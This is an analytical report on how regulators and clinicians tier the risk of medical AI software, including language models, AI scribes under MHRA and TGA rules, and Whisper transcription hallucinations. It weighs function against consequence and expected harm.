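FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces the nine-cell table, but American law does not use it to decide which decision-support software is a device. In 2016, Congress enacted the four criteria for excluding such software, and none mentions how ill the patient is.

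Under these criteria, the stroke program is a device because it processes medical images, and the insulin calculator cannot use the exclusion because it advises patients instead of professionals. The sepsis reference tool could fall outside device law if it shows doctors the evidence behind each option. Transparency can therefore exempt a product from regulation altogether in the United States, although it has no effect on the product's category in the 2014 framework.

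FDA's January 2026 guidance still ties oversight partly to consequence, because urgency is one of its criteria. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours therefore remains under FDA oversight. By the same reasoning, the sepsis tool might remain under oversight after all, since sepsis can kill within hours.

### Clinicians' rankings for language models

Clinicians have adapted the idea to language models, many of which have no declared medical purpose for a regulator to assess. Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues published a four-tier version in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* in 2026. It ranks uses by potential harm, with stronger safeguards where the potential harm is greater.

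| Tier | Examples | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Appointment scheduling, explaining asthma to patients | Local procedures, approved prompts, human sign-off before publication |
| Moderate | Record summaries, symptom checkers, draft referrals | Clinician review, staff training, audit logs |
| High | Individual treatment plans, cancer risk prediction, discharge summaries | Clinical validation, defined limits on use, approval by several disciplines, control of model updates |
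| Critical | Autonomous prescribing, mental health chatbots without clinician oversight | No routine use without regulatory approval, safety trials, explicit consent and a human override |

The critical tier also includes research that uses patient datasets. Such research may threaten privacy, but unlike an automatic prescription, it does not put a patient at immediate clinical risk. The ranking therefore combines different kinds of harm, and a hospital that used it to allocate clinical checks might apply safeguards designed for automatic prescribing to a study of patient records.

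The three-tier intensive care framework from Devanand and colleagues adds reversibility as a criterion. A wrong ventilator setting can injure a patient's lungs before anyone notices, while staff can cross a mistaken item off the ward-round checklist. Responsibility expands with each tier, from the individual clinician to the department and then the institution.

Devanand and colleagues assign tiers to uses, so they hold that the same output can be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another. In education, for example, they place exam preparation in the lowest tier, but they place material that trainees will apply at the bedside in the middle tier, where clinicians must check it against authoritative sources. A trainee who memorises a faulty resuscitation procedure may lose a mark in an exam, but a patient may die if the trainee follows it in an emergency.

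Discharge summaries are in the lowest of three tiers in the intensive care framework but the second highest of four in the other. Devanand and colleagues have in mind a draft that a clinician corrects before anyone relies on it, and for that draft the low tier seems right. But once the hospital sends the summary, a family doctor may stop a blood thinner because of a mistake in it, and the patient is no longer on a ward where someone might notice. Two groups of clinicians who both rank by harm can reach different answers because they picture the same document at different stages.

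### Why severity comes first

Oversight exists to prevent harm, so tiering by harm needs less justification than tiering by anything else. A tenfold overdose of morphine does a patient the same harm whether the number came from an old record or a language model invented it. The technology matters to that patient only because it affects how often such errors happen.

The severity of errors also varies enormously. Suppose a text generator that writes sleep leaflets makes mistakes 50 times as often as a record search that finds allergies in an emergency department. The search can still do more expected harm, because a death is far more than 50 times as bad as a poor night's sleep. Ranking the two tools by severity alone would put them in the right order. Such a ranking would be less useful for tools with similar stakes, or where staff catch nearly every error before it reaches a patient.

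Hospitals can also judge severity without access to a model's code. An intensive care doctor can know what a tenfold overdose does without knowing how neural networks work. Such knowledge also stays valid longer than a description of the software. The 2014 table predates today's language models, but an insulin calculator still falls in the same category whether it uses a fixed formula or a neural network. The functional schemes have needed more frequent revisions, such as the European exception for searches that use language processing.

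COCIR reports that most legislators outside Europe have avoided or abandoned the terms "inform" and "drive". The table also accounts only for harm from individual decisions, so the number of users does not affect the category, even though slightly bad advice to ten million people could do more total damage than an occasional disaster in a single stroke unit.

### Does significance describe function?

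A defender of functional tiers could object that half of the table also ranks function, since "treats", "drives" and "informs" all describe what an output does. The definition of informing even includes aggregating relevant information, which is a technical operation. COCIR notes that the definition also mentions offering options, but doesn't make clear whether software must do both. If it must, a program that lists three possible treatments could inform a decision, while a program that names one would drive it, so the level would depend partly on the format of the answer.

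The allergy tool's category depends on which of two accurate descriptions is used. If it is described as aggregating information, it informs a critical decision and is in Category II. If it is described as supporting the safe use of medicines, which IMDRF lists under driving clinical management, it is in Category III.

Yet significance can change while function stays the same. IMDRF describes software that highlights trends from a wearable monitor for people with heart failure. In one version only the patient sees the trends, while in the other a health professional also sees them and may use them to decide on treatment. Both versions perform the same operation on the same data, so ranking them by novelty would give no reason to separate them, even though their outputs have different roles in care.

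The objection is therefore right about the wording but wrong about the underlying idea. Significance is partly a measure of how likely an error is to reach the patient, while seriousness measures the damage the error can do. When software only informs a clinician, the clinician usually has other evidence and some time, so there is a fair chance of catching a mistake. When software treats a patient directly, there may be no such chance. The table does not include how often the software makes errors.

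## The case for using both

The case for combining the two rankings is that each supplies part of a forecast of harm. Testers can use a program's technical function to decide which errors to look for, and it may also help them predict how common those errors are. For example, a program that advises on treatment can reason badly from correct facts, which a plain search cannot do. Testers can then use the consequence of the decision to predict how bad the errors would be.

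Device engineers already split the probability of harm into two parts, as Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* explains. P1 is the chance that a dangerous situation arises, and P2 is the chance that it then injures someone. Under IEC 62304, a standard for developing medical device software, the convention of setting the chance of software failure to 1 applies only when a maker determines the software's safety class, according to the Johner Institute.

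In FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs, the amount of checking depends on "model risk". DiMe, a digital medicine society, explains that model risk combines the consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence, meaning how much its output contributes relative to other evidence. Influence resembles IMDRF's significance of information, so both factors concern the decision and neither concerns the output's novelty. The model's error rate matters later, when the company has to show that the model performs well enough for its level of risk.

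### Harm levels and autonomy

Some hospital schemes combine function with consequence. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, define their lowest tier mostly by function, as administrative drafting and internal summaries. They define their highest tier by consequence, as systems that influence diagnosis or treatment. Between them are documents for clinicians and drafts of decision support that a human must sign off. The boundary with the highest tier is unclear, because a draft recommendation can also influence treatment and the highest tier also requires sign-off.

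A more detailed scheme adds autonomy, meaning how much a system does without asking. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 223 studies of agents, which are systems that work through a task in several steps and may use other software. It proposes four risk levels, shown here with illustrative examples.

| Level | What an error mainly does | Illustration |
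|---|---|---|
| R0 | Disrupts administration, privacy or compliance | Booking a clinic room |
| R1 | Misinforms a patient without directly driving care | Explaining what a vaccine does |
| R2 | Influences diagnosis, triage or treatment planning | Suggesting a cause of chest pain |
| R3 | Triggers immediate harm through a direct or urgent action | Changing the rate of a drip |

The level reflects the worst plausible harm in the intended workflow, so R0 to R3 by themselves are a ranking by consequence. Xu and colleagues combine them with four levels of autonomy. An A0 agent only suggests, and an A1 agent writes drafts that a person must approve. An A2 agent can act only after passing checks, and high-risk steps need explicit human authorisation. An A3 agent completes tasks without step-by-step approval. The survey found no fully autonomous A3 systems in use.

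The minimum controls depend mainly on autonomy. For A0, they include traceable claims and a log of outputs. An A2 agent also needs limits on its access to other software and, where feasible, a way to reverse its actions. An A3 agent needs real-time supervision and an immediate stop mechanism. This makes sense because autonomy affects whether anyone can catch an error before it takes effect, and neither novelty nor severity measures that.

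However, the grid lists A2 controls only for R1 to R3, although the survey describes hospital automation, whose risks are mainly administrative, as typically A2. A booking agent that makes its own reservations therefore has no matching entry. Xu and colleagues intend the levels as a practical aid to oversight, not a regulatory classification.

A tool's risk can also change from patient to patient. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* treats booking a follow-up visit as usually low risk, but higher risk if the patient has had recent low blood pressure or blood tests that suggest failing kidneys. It recommends that the software assign risk based on the patient's condition, any missing information and the consequence of a wrong recommendation. A single tier for the product would be too strict for some patients or too lenient for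 others.

### MedVAL grades each output

Tiering by product also means that a product's accurate notes get the same oversight as its dangerous ones. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) instead presents MedVAL, a method that trains a language model to compare each output with its source and assign it one of four risk levels. Level 1 needs no expert review, Level 2 makes review optional, Level 3 requires it, and Level 4 requires an expert to rewrite the text.

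Each grade combines the two principles, because the model checks for unsupported content and assesses whether it could affect care. In one example, a radiologist's findings gave no sign of pneumonia, but the AI summary called the scan suggestive of it, and a physician graded the summary Level 4. Another summary received Level 3 after adding that doctors might need to watch for future infections, which the source did not mention. MedVAL also checks for omissions.

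The training needs no grades from physicians. A model writes a clean text and a deliberately corrupted one, with the intended corruption *d* set at 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A validator model then estimates the corruption of the clean text, *a*, and of the corrupted text, *b*. The pair's consistency score is

1 − [*a*² + (*b* − *d*)² + (*b* − *a* − *d*)²] / 6.

The researchers train on pairs that score at least 0.9. If the validator correctly gives the clean text 0, a pair passes when *b* is one level away from *d* but fails when it is two levels away. Some confusion between neighbouring levels can therefore enter the training data, including between Levels 2 and 3, where review becomes compulsory.

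Twelve physicians graded 840 outputs from six tasks to test the method. On the 90 outputs that several physicians graded, their agreement was 0.848 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. Agreement varied by task, from 0.560 for summaries of patients' questions to 0.943 for Spanish translations of hospital records. With MedVAL training, the models' average accuracy in separating safe outputs (Levels 1 and 2) from unsafe ones rose from 71% to 81%. The most accurate combination of models detected 87% of the unsafe outputs. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

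The test can't show how often language models make dangerous errors in practice, because the researchers requested errors in about three-quarters of the outputs. MedVAL also receives only the text and its source, so it can detect that a summary omits a blood thinner, but not that a surgeon will read the summary in ten minutes.

### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula shows what a forecast of harm needs:

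**expected severe harms = uses × error rate × share of errors not caught × share of uncaught errors that cause severe harm**

The table applies it to four tools. All the figures are invented.

| Tool | Uses | Error rate | Errors not caught | Uncaught errors that cause severe harm | Expected severe harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy retrieval | 100,000 | 0.1% | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Leaflet generator | 100,000 | 3% | 80% | 0.05% | 1.2 |
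| Sepsis treatment adviser | 2,000 | 5% | 30% | 30% | 9 |
| Routine scribe | 1,000,000 | 2% | 40% | 0.2% | 16 |

The allergy tool, for example, makes 100 errors in 100,000 searches. Staff miss 60 of them, and 6 of those cause severe harm.

The three rankings, with 1 as the highest, are as follows.

| Tool | Output novelty | Decision consequence | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scribe | 3 | 3 | 1 |
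| Sepsis treatment adviser | Joint 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Allergy retrieval | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Leaflet generator | Joint 1 | 4 | 4 |

The adviser and the leaflet generator rank highest on novelty because they produce new content, while the scribe mostly rewords a conversation. The adviser and the allergy tool rank highest on consequence because they affect urgent treatment. The scribe causes the most harm, but neither ranking puts it above third.

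The scribe ranks first because of its volume. It causes one severe harm in 62,500 uses, compared with about one in 220 for the adviser, but people use it 500 times as often. If all four tools were used equally often, the order would match the ranking by consequence. The order can also change with how often clinicians catch errors. If they missed 60% of the adviser's errors instead of 30%, the adviser would cause 18 severe harms and rank first. Neither scheme measures volume or how often people catch a particular tool's errors.

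Function and consequence are both useful in the formula because ignoring either one changes the ranking. If an assessor ignores differences in reliability and sets every error rate to 100%, the allergy tool rises from third place to first, with 6,000 expected harms, even though it is the most reliable of the four. If the assessor instead ignores severity and counts uncaught errors, the sepsis adviser falls to last place, with 30 errors against the scribe's 8,000.

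Total harm and harm per use matter for different decisions. A patient with sepsis has good reason to care about the one-in-220 risk. A health service with money to improve one tool might choose the scribe, because halving its error rate would prevent eight severe harms, while halving the adviser's would prevent four or five.

*ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for AI-assisted psychotherapy in virtual reality, includes scale of use, which most tiering schemes omit. It gives a tool up to three points for its number of monthly users and up to three for each of six other factors, such as clinical risk and autonomy. A total of 14 or more puts the tool in the strictest tier, and a total of 7 or less puts it in the lightest. The points for scale stop rising at 500 monthly users, so a tool with a million users gets no more points for scale than one with 500.

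Adding the points also lets low scores offset high ones. A tool used in routine clinical service for suicidal patients would score three points for clinical risk and three for its stage of deployment. If it scored zero on the other factors, it would be in the lightest tier.

Kumar, Sporn and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance*, use a different formula. They score clinical impact, data sensitivity and the hospital's dependence on the system from 0 to 1, then take the square root of the sum of the squares. A result of 0.8 or more puts a system in the highest of five tiers. A billing program with no clinical impact but a data sensitivity of 0.8 could therefore share a tier with a robotic surgical assistant. The formula omits the error rate and the number of uses, so it can't estimate expected harm.

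### More boundaries to dispute

Assessors already struggle to apply one axis, as their disagreements over NHS apps showed, and a second gives them something else to dispute. If two assessors agreed on 80% of products on each axis, and their disagreements on the two axes were independent, they would agree on both for only 64%.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* sorts clinical AI uses into green, yellow and red zones, but a doctor could move from green to yellow without typing anything different. Chart summaries for a clinician to review are green and medication summaries are yellow, although a useful chart summary usually lists the patient's medicines. Similarly, brainstorming possible diagnoses for personal reflection is green, while diagnostic suggestions are yellow.

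One reply is that a dispute over an estimate matters only if it could change the tier. In the invented example, the leaflet generator's error rate would have to be five times as high to match the allergy tool's expected harm, so assessors need not argue over whether the rate is 3% or 4%. They should spend more time on the scribe, because it would fall below the sepsis adviser if 0.1% of its uncaught errors caused severe harm instead of 0.2%.

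The physicians in the MedVAL study also agreed fairly well on grades that combined both principles, at least for most tasks. But they had an actual text to judge, while a committee classifying a new product has only a description and perhaps a demonstration.

### Estimates without field data

The inputs to the formula are seldom known in advance. In their review, Xu and colleagues found only six pilot deployments and six prospective studies with real patients, compared with 103 that relied mainly on benchmarks. Ferreira and Rosa found real-world clinical use in 9 of 78 studies of language models. Only 9 of the 78 described monitoring after deployment, and direct safety outcomes were rare.

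Errors in the guesses can also multiply. If the error rate and the two shares could each be three times too high or too low, the result could be 27 times too high or too low. That is enough to reverse the order of all four tools, so a hospital that reported "16 expected harms" on such evidence would overstate its precision.

Supporters can answer that a rough estimate is better than leaving these factors out. A hospital can count how often it uses a system, and testers can measure error rates before launch. The share of errors that reviewers catch is harder to establish, because it depends on how people behave in a busy clinic. A provisional tier could be based on cautious guesses for the missing figures until monitoring provides measured ones.

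The formula can also set a target for testing. Suppose a hospital would accept at most one severe harm from the sepsis adviser in 2,000 uses. If the other figures stay the same, the error rate must be no higher than 1 / (2,000 × 0.3 × 0.3), or about 0.56%. Around 540 representative test cases without an error would support that limit with 95% confidence. FDA's draft similarly links the criteria for acceptable performance to model risk. Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) describes a central question as whether there is enough evidence for a specific use, given that risk.

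### Rare catastrophes

An average doesn't show how harm is distributed. The allergy tool's six expected harms a year could come from six unrelated mistakes every year, or from a fault that occurs once a decade, gives thousands of patients the wrong lists and severely harms 60 people in a day. The formula gives the same annual average in both cases. It also gives a death the same weight as a serious but survivable injury.

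Average performance can also hide errors that affect particular groups of patients. A scribe might work well for most people but repeatedly make mistakes with those who have a speech impairment. Only five of the 78 studies that Ferreira and Rosa reviewed had planned audits of how the models performed for different groups.

A sensible compromise is to let consequence set a minimum tier and use expected harm only to raise it. The sepsis adviser would then stay in a high tier even if only a few doctors used it, and the scribe could move up to that tier because of its volume. Xu and colleagues' rule, which bases the risk level on the worst plausible harm, could set the minimum.

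One drawback of the minimum is that a hospital would have to keep checking an allergy tool closely even after years of nearly perfect results. The minimum also does little to limit a fault that affects many patients at once. To limit such faults, the hospital could try each software update on one ward first and keep the old version ready on the others.

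## AI scribes: one product, different answers

The routine scribe caused the most harm in the invented example because clinicians used it a million times. Real scribes are spreading through British hospitals and surgeries, and their legal position changed in 2026 although the software stayed the same. NHS England had relied on a rule based on what a scribe does with a conversation, which the MHRA replaced with one based on what the maker intends the scribe for.

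### The British rule changes

NHS England published *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* on 27 April 2025. The trade site PharmiWeb reported that NHS England had worked on it with the MHRA, and that suppliers now had to treat any scribe that produced summaries as a medical device. This created two tiers based on technical function, with device law covering tools that summarised a consultation but not those that only transcribed it, regardless of how the summary was later used.

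Suppliers had to register their scribes only as class I medical devices, a class in which makers certify their own products. NHS England also made class I status a condition of joining its national registry of scribe suppliers, which became available on 16 January 2026. Class I registration showed that a company had accepted duties such as keeping a technical file, monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents to MHRA, but not that anyone outside the company had tested the scribe.

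Under the guidance of 29 July 2026, MHRA treats a scribe as a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A scribe falls outside device law if its maker intends it only to produce transcripts, summaries, draft letters or suggested clinical codes, and a clinician reviews the output. Using a large language model does not by itself change a scribe's status.

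NHS England revised its text on the same day, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird. NHS England now refers readers to MHRA instead of saying which scribes are medical devices. Suppliers need to register with MHRA only if device law applies to them, but an NHS clinical safety standard still covers every digital health product, whether or not it is a device. A checklist for buyers still includes the question of whether a scribe takes its summary directly from the transcript or combines information to create something new. The product's legal status used to depend on a similar question.

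In HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026), Lawrence Tallon, MHRA's chief executive, says the agency is setting out "which functions" of scribes count as devices. That description fits most of the guidance's nine examples, but two with exactly the same function are classified differently.

### One summary, two brochures

In Example 2, a scribe summarises a consultation, and a clinician corrects the summary before saving it. The maker presents it as help with paperwork, so it is not a medical device. The scribe in Example 7 is identical, but it is a medical device because its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

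MHRA does not give a class for Example 7, but its rules suggest that the claim could put the product in class IIa. That class includes devices that allow "direct diagnosis", and a maker can meet that description by claiming that the product supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks. On that reading, one sentence in a brochure could take a scribe from no device regulation to expensive certification by an outside body.

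The rule has two reasonable defences. A doctor who has heard that a summary guides diagnosis may rely on it more than one who thinks of it as typing, so the claim can change the consequence of an error. And a company that sells a product by promising better outcomes should have to produce evidence for them. However, the person who reads the brochure is often a procurement manager, and if the doctor never sees the claim, a mistake in the summary puts the patient in the same danger with either product. The rule also rewards a maker for deleting the claim without changing anything else.

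A maker cannot exempt a diagnostic product from device law just by describing it as administrative. In Example 6, the company describes its scribe as administrative, but users can press a button for "insights" that include possible diagnoses and treatments, so MHRA counts it as a device. Under the new rule, MHRA still considers a product's function, but as evidence of what the maker intends.

In Example 8, the most autonomous case, the scribe saves its transcript to the patient's record without review, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs, and orders them. MHRA classes this as a device because the software makes decisions that a clinician would otherwise make or oversee. The administrative examples all assume that a clinician checks the output, so a scribe that saved unreviewed notes but ordered nothing would match neither them nor Example 8.

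A scribe can also prepare test orders without becoming a device. Under Example 3, it can turn a consultation into structured entries, including entries for order sets, if a clinician confirms them and the software recommends nothing new. So if a doctor said "let's get a chest X-ray", the scribe could prepare the request. It would become a device if it recommended an X-ray the doctor had not mentioned.

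Hospitals may cross this line through a software update. In NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter that Tallon co-signed, the two organisations expect scribes to start ordering medicines and diagnostic tests. They tell hospitals to buy products that can connect to the patient record, partly to support such functions. They also tell hospitals to have a process for spotting changes that alter a product's legal status. Makers must check for this whenever they change a product.

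Once a scribe counts as a device, the British rules take little account of how ill the patient is. They still follow the old European directive, which puts software for direct diagnosis in class IIa. The higher class IIb covers monitoring of vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger. A scribe that suggests tennis elbow and one that suggests a torn aorta could therefore share a class. In Northern Ireland, EU law applies, and Rule 11 could put the second scribe in class III because a wrong decision could kill the patient.

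### The Australian test of added content

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), also starts from intended purpose. It uses many of the same examples as MHRA, including the summariser that becomes a device because of its marketing. But it also tests the output. A scribe that records, transcribes or translates a consultation is not a device if it adds no clinical content or suggestions that the health professional did not explicitly state.

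The TGA applies the test to seven functions, which work roughly as follows.

| Function | Outside device law | Inside device law |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a patient's history | Lays out the complete information | Picks out or ranks parts of it to suggest a diagnosis or treatment |
| Drafting a referral | Passes on what the practitioner said or wrote | Adds a diagnosis or treatment of its own |
| Summarising a record | Condenses it without judging clinical importance | Selects or interprets entries to suggest a diagnosis or treatment |
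| Coding | Codes what the consultation already documented | Draws diagnostic conclusions from the codes |
| Finding reference material | Displays a guideline | Applies the guideline to this patient to suggest a diagnosis or treatment |
| Answering through a chatbot | Helps the user find and filter information | Reaches a clinical conclusion that the practitioner had not |
| Offering "insights" | Rearranges existing information | Proposes a diagnosis, test, treatment or follow-up that the practitioner had not identified |

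The TGA generally counts a product as a medical device when the product originates a clinical suggestion. This resembles output novelty, but the TGA compares the output with what the practitioner has said or identified, not only with the source the software received. Suppose a scribe copies a sentence from a guideline word for word and tells the doctor that it applies to the patient. The sentence adds nothing to the guideline, so a simple novelty ranking would treat it as retrieval. But it is new to the consultation, so the TGA would count the scribe as a device.

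The test is less clear for software that selects information without suggesting anything. A record summariser stays outside device law only if it does not assess clinical significance, and comes under it only if it selects or interprets information to generate a suggestion. A program that selects ten entries as relevant from 200 pages of notes, and does nothing more, fits neither description.

One of the TGA's examples suggests that such a program is a device. A scribe that drafts discharge letters may use the patient's record, but it must not decide what in the record is relevant. MHRA's matching example has no such condition. The TGA does allow a scribe to summarise a conversation, which also involves choosing what to keep. It may treat the two tasks differently because the clinician took part in the conversation and might notice a gap in the summary, whereas nobody may have read the whole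 record.

The Australian rules are stricter only in some respects. A scribe that suggests diagnoses need not be entered on the national device register if it only makes recommendations to health professionals, does not replace their judgement, does not analyse information from another medical device, and shows how it reached each recommendation. It is still a device, unlike software that meets the similar American criteria, and its maker must notify the TGA and meet the safety and performance requirements.

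The table compares what would happen to one scribe as its maker adds features. The first column of answers follows PharmiWeb's account of the 2025 rule.

| Version of the scribe | NHS England, 2025 | MHRA, 2026 | TGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types a transcript | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Summarises the consultation | Device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Gives the same summary but claims to guide diagnosis | Device | Device | Device |
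| Drafts a letter after choosing relevant items from the record | Device | Not a device if it adds nothing new | Unclear, possibly a device |
| Suggests diagnoses | Device | Device | Device, but possibly exempt from registration |
| Orders tests that it has chosen itself | Device | Device | Device |

None of these rules depends on what condition the patient might have, so each one treats a summary for a podiatry clinic the same way as a summary for a ward of sepsis patients.

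### Does a summary involve medical judgement?

The Royal College of Physicians objects that scribes do more than take notes. It argues that to write a summary, the software has to interpret a conversation and select the important parts, which can influence a later decision. It calls such tools "inference machines". If doctors use the summaries to diagnose and treat people, the college finds it hard to see how the software differs from decision support.

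A patient might mention, while putting on her coat, that her father died suddenly at 41. A transcript includes the remark along with the talk about parking. A summariser has to classify it as family history or small talk. If it omits the remark as small talk, the doctor may approve the note because everything in it is true, and the next doctor will have no reason to look for an inherited heart condition.

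Under MHRA's guidance, software can produce clinically useful output without being a medical device. Software that reproduces a medical textbook on a screen is not diagnostic, even though doctors consult the book to make diagnoses. Similarly, a summary of a meeting between clinical experts may contain valuable advice, but MHRA does not regard documenting the meeting as a medical purpose.

The textbook is a poor comparison because a digital copy keeps every page, while a summary leaves material out. The meeting is a closer comparison, and it supports MHRA on the narrow legal point. Someone can judge what is relevant for an administrative purpose, as a medical secretary does when condensing a long dictation without trying to diagnose or treat the patient.

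The college has the better argument about the danger. MHRA gives no reason to think that omissions are rare or harmless, and the guidance discusses hallucination but not omission. Neither side offers figures on how often summaries go wrong. They disagree partly because MHRA is interpreting regulations from 2002, while the college is saying what oversight patients need now.

The college also worries that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the blame for a bad note if the scribe is not a device. The July letter tends to confirm that clinicians and hospitals carry much of the burden, because it makes users responsible for reviewing and approving the output before anyone relies on it. But users also had to check their notes under the old rule. The change is that the maker loses its legal duty, as a device maker, to monitor its scribe and report serious incidents.

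The objection is weaker on compatibility. Dr Anne Kinderlerer, the college's lead on digital health, says the MHRA's decision risks leaving the health service with tools that cannot work together. But registering scribes in class I would not make computer systems compatible, and NHS England already tells hospitals to buy scribes that connect to patient records, whatever the scribes' legal status.

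In Australia, the campaign group Digital Rights Watch asks the TGA, in its report *Off the Record*, to register AI scribes as medical devices and act against companies that do not comply. A rule for the whole category would remove companies' incentive to rewrite their brochures to avoid registration. It would also treat a plain transcription tool the same as a scribe that drafts treatment plans, unless the regulator put them in different classes.

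### Nine products out of 118

The earlier British rule was stricter than market practice. For *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, researchers searched the web, NHS procurement sites, MHRA's register and suppliers' own material between 1 and 15 November 2025. They found 118 products marketed as AI scribes for healthcare. Nine explicitly claimed to be class I devices, and the researchers could confirm register entries for only six of them.

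Fifteen of the 118 products were not accessible to users in the UK, but excluding them would still keep the share that claimed device status below one in ten. The published access categories add up to 121 products rather than 118, but the difference does not affect the conclusion.

The other 109 products were not necessarily breaking the rule. Some may only have transcribed, and a company could have registered a product without mentioning it on its website. The researchers say only that the NHS guidance indicates many scribes "may" fall within device law. They also collected their data before the national supplier registry opened. Still, a family doctor would usually have struggled to find out whether a scribe was a registered device. Suppliers were much more willing to discuss privacy, and 88 products had a data protection statement, though few offered evidence to support it.

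MHRA's guidance then removed much of the apparent problem, although no product had changed. A scribe that only summarised and had never registered was now correctly unregistered. Companies that had registered their scribes had taken on duties that the new rule might not require. The maker of TORTUS may be one of them. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes TORTUS as a self-declared class I device, but its status now depends on what its maker claims for it.

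### An investigation and a national commission

In August 2026, the month after MHRA published its guidance, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, adoption is accelerating, but people do not fully understand the effects on safety, and national work has focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients. Investigators will ask how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm, what the safety risks are, and how local and national bodies understand their responsibilities.

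HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027, about a year after the rule change. It is focusing on acute hospital care for adults, so the findings may not transfer to general practice, where a doctor may see many patients in a row with unrelated problems. HSSIB also doubts that the routes for reporting AI incidents are mature enough to reveal new risks, so a low number of reports would be weak evidence that scribes are safe.

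MHRA had meanwhile set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The commission published its full recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). Six weeks earlier, the July letter had described the scribe guidance as reflecting the commission's call for a clear approach in proportion to risk.

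Two of the commission's proposals bear directly on scribes. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants to update the definition of a medical device, to make it clearer when regulation applies to software and AI, and wants a classification system that deals with the "known limitations" of class I. Many makers place their own AI products in that class, which leaves regulators and hospitals with a limited understanding of the benefits and risks. The commission thinks some of these products may need more than self-registration before use, while low-risk devices should still be treated proportionately.

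Strengthening the class I rules would not affect a scribe that only summarises, because it is not in any class. Widening the definition of a device could bring it back into device law, but under the current class I rules its maker would again certify its own product. To get an outside check on whether summaries leave out important facts, the government would need to widen the definition and also require that check for at least some scribes.

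The commission's other ideas have the same limit. It recommends staged authorisation, under which a new AI model would start with close supervision and be used more widely once it had performed safely, and continuous monitoring of AI-enabled devices after release. Monitoring seems especially useful for scribes, since a small rate of omissions may be visible only across thousands of consultations. But the recommendation as MHRA describes it concerns medical devices, so similar checks on a summariser outside the definition would have to come from its supplier and the hospital.

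The UK government's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), published on 6 October, accepted all 44 recommendations and set out a UK-wide approach to carrying them out, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). On the same day, MHRA opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how regulation works on real products. The new phase will study how to monitor AI-enabled medical devices after release. Accepting the recommendations did not itself amend the 2002 regulations, so the July guidance remains the working guide for anyone who sells or buys a scribe in Great Britain.

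## Do errors increase with novelty?

The dispute between the Royal College of Physicians and the MHRA lacked figures, but researchers have counted errors in summaries and other kinds of output. Their results can test the main claim behind functional tiers, which is that systems make more errors when they add more of their own content. If so, error rates should be lowest for retrieval and rise through transcription and summarising to generation.

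### Invented sentences in transcripts

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues checked whether Whisper, a speech recognition model from 2022, added sentences that nobody had said. They used more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports their finding that about 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were classed as harmful because they perpetuated violence, made up associations or implied false authority. The 38% therefore does not measure the risk of wrong treatment.

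Whisper can add words because it writes a transcript much as a chatbot writes a reply. It produces the text piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit both the sound and the words it has already written. When speech is clear, the sound largely determines the text. During a pause or a burst of noise, the sound gives almost no guidance, but the model has learned from 680,000 hours of recordings what transcripts usually contain, so it may write a plausible phrase anyway. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) notes that the piece-by-piece method amplifies the problem. An invented phrase becomes part of the context for whatever the model writes next.

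*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the invented text is often a stock phrase, such as an acknowledgment or a line that resembles a subtitle. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes how Whisper can also get stuck in a loop and repeat earlier text. Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with long pauses or weak voices. Consultations have long pauses when the doctor examines the patient or types. Patients who are breathless or recovering from a stroke may also stop mid-sentence, so some of the sickest patients could get the least accurate transcripts.

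Later researchers tested recordings that contain no speech, where any text is an error. In a 2025 test, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.88% for the same model on different recordings. They then adjusted the model's internal activity, which cut the rate to 27.33% but slightly reduced its accuracy on real speech. In tests for *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), the newer speech models Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of noise-only files, while a model that had learned to recognise uncertain sound did so for 4.5%.

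These are stress tests, and real consultations rarely consist only of noise. But the tests show how much the error rate can vary within a single function. All of these systems transcribe, so they would be in the same tier.

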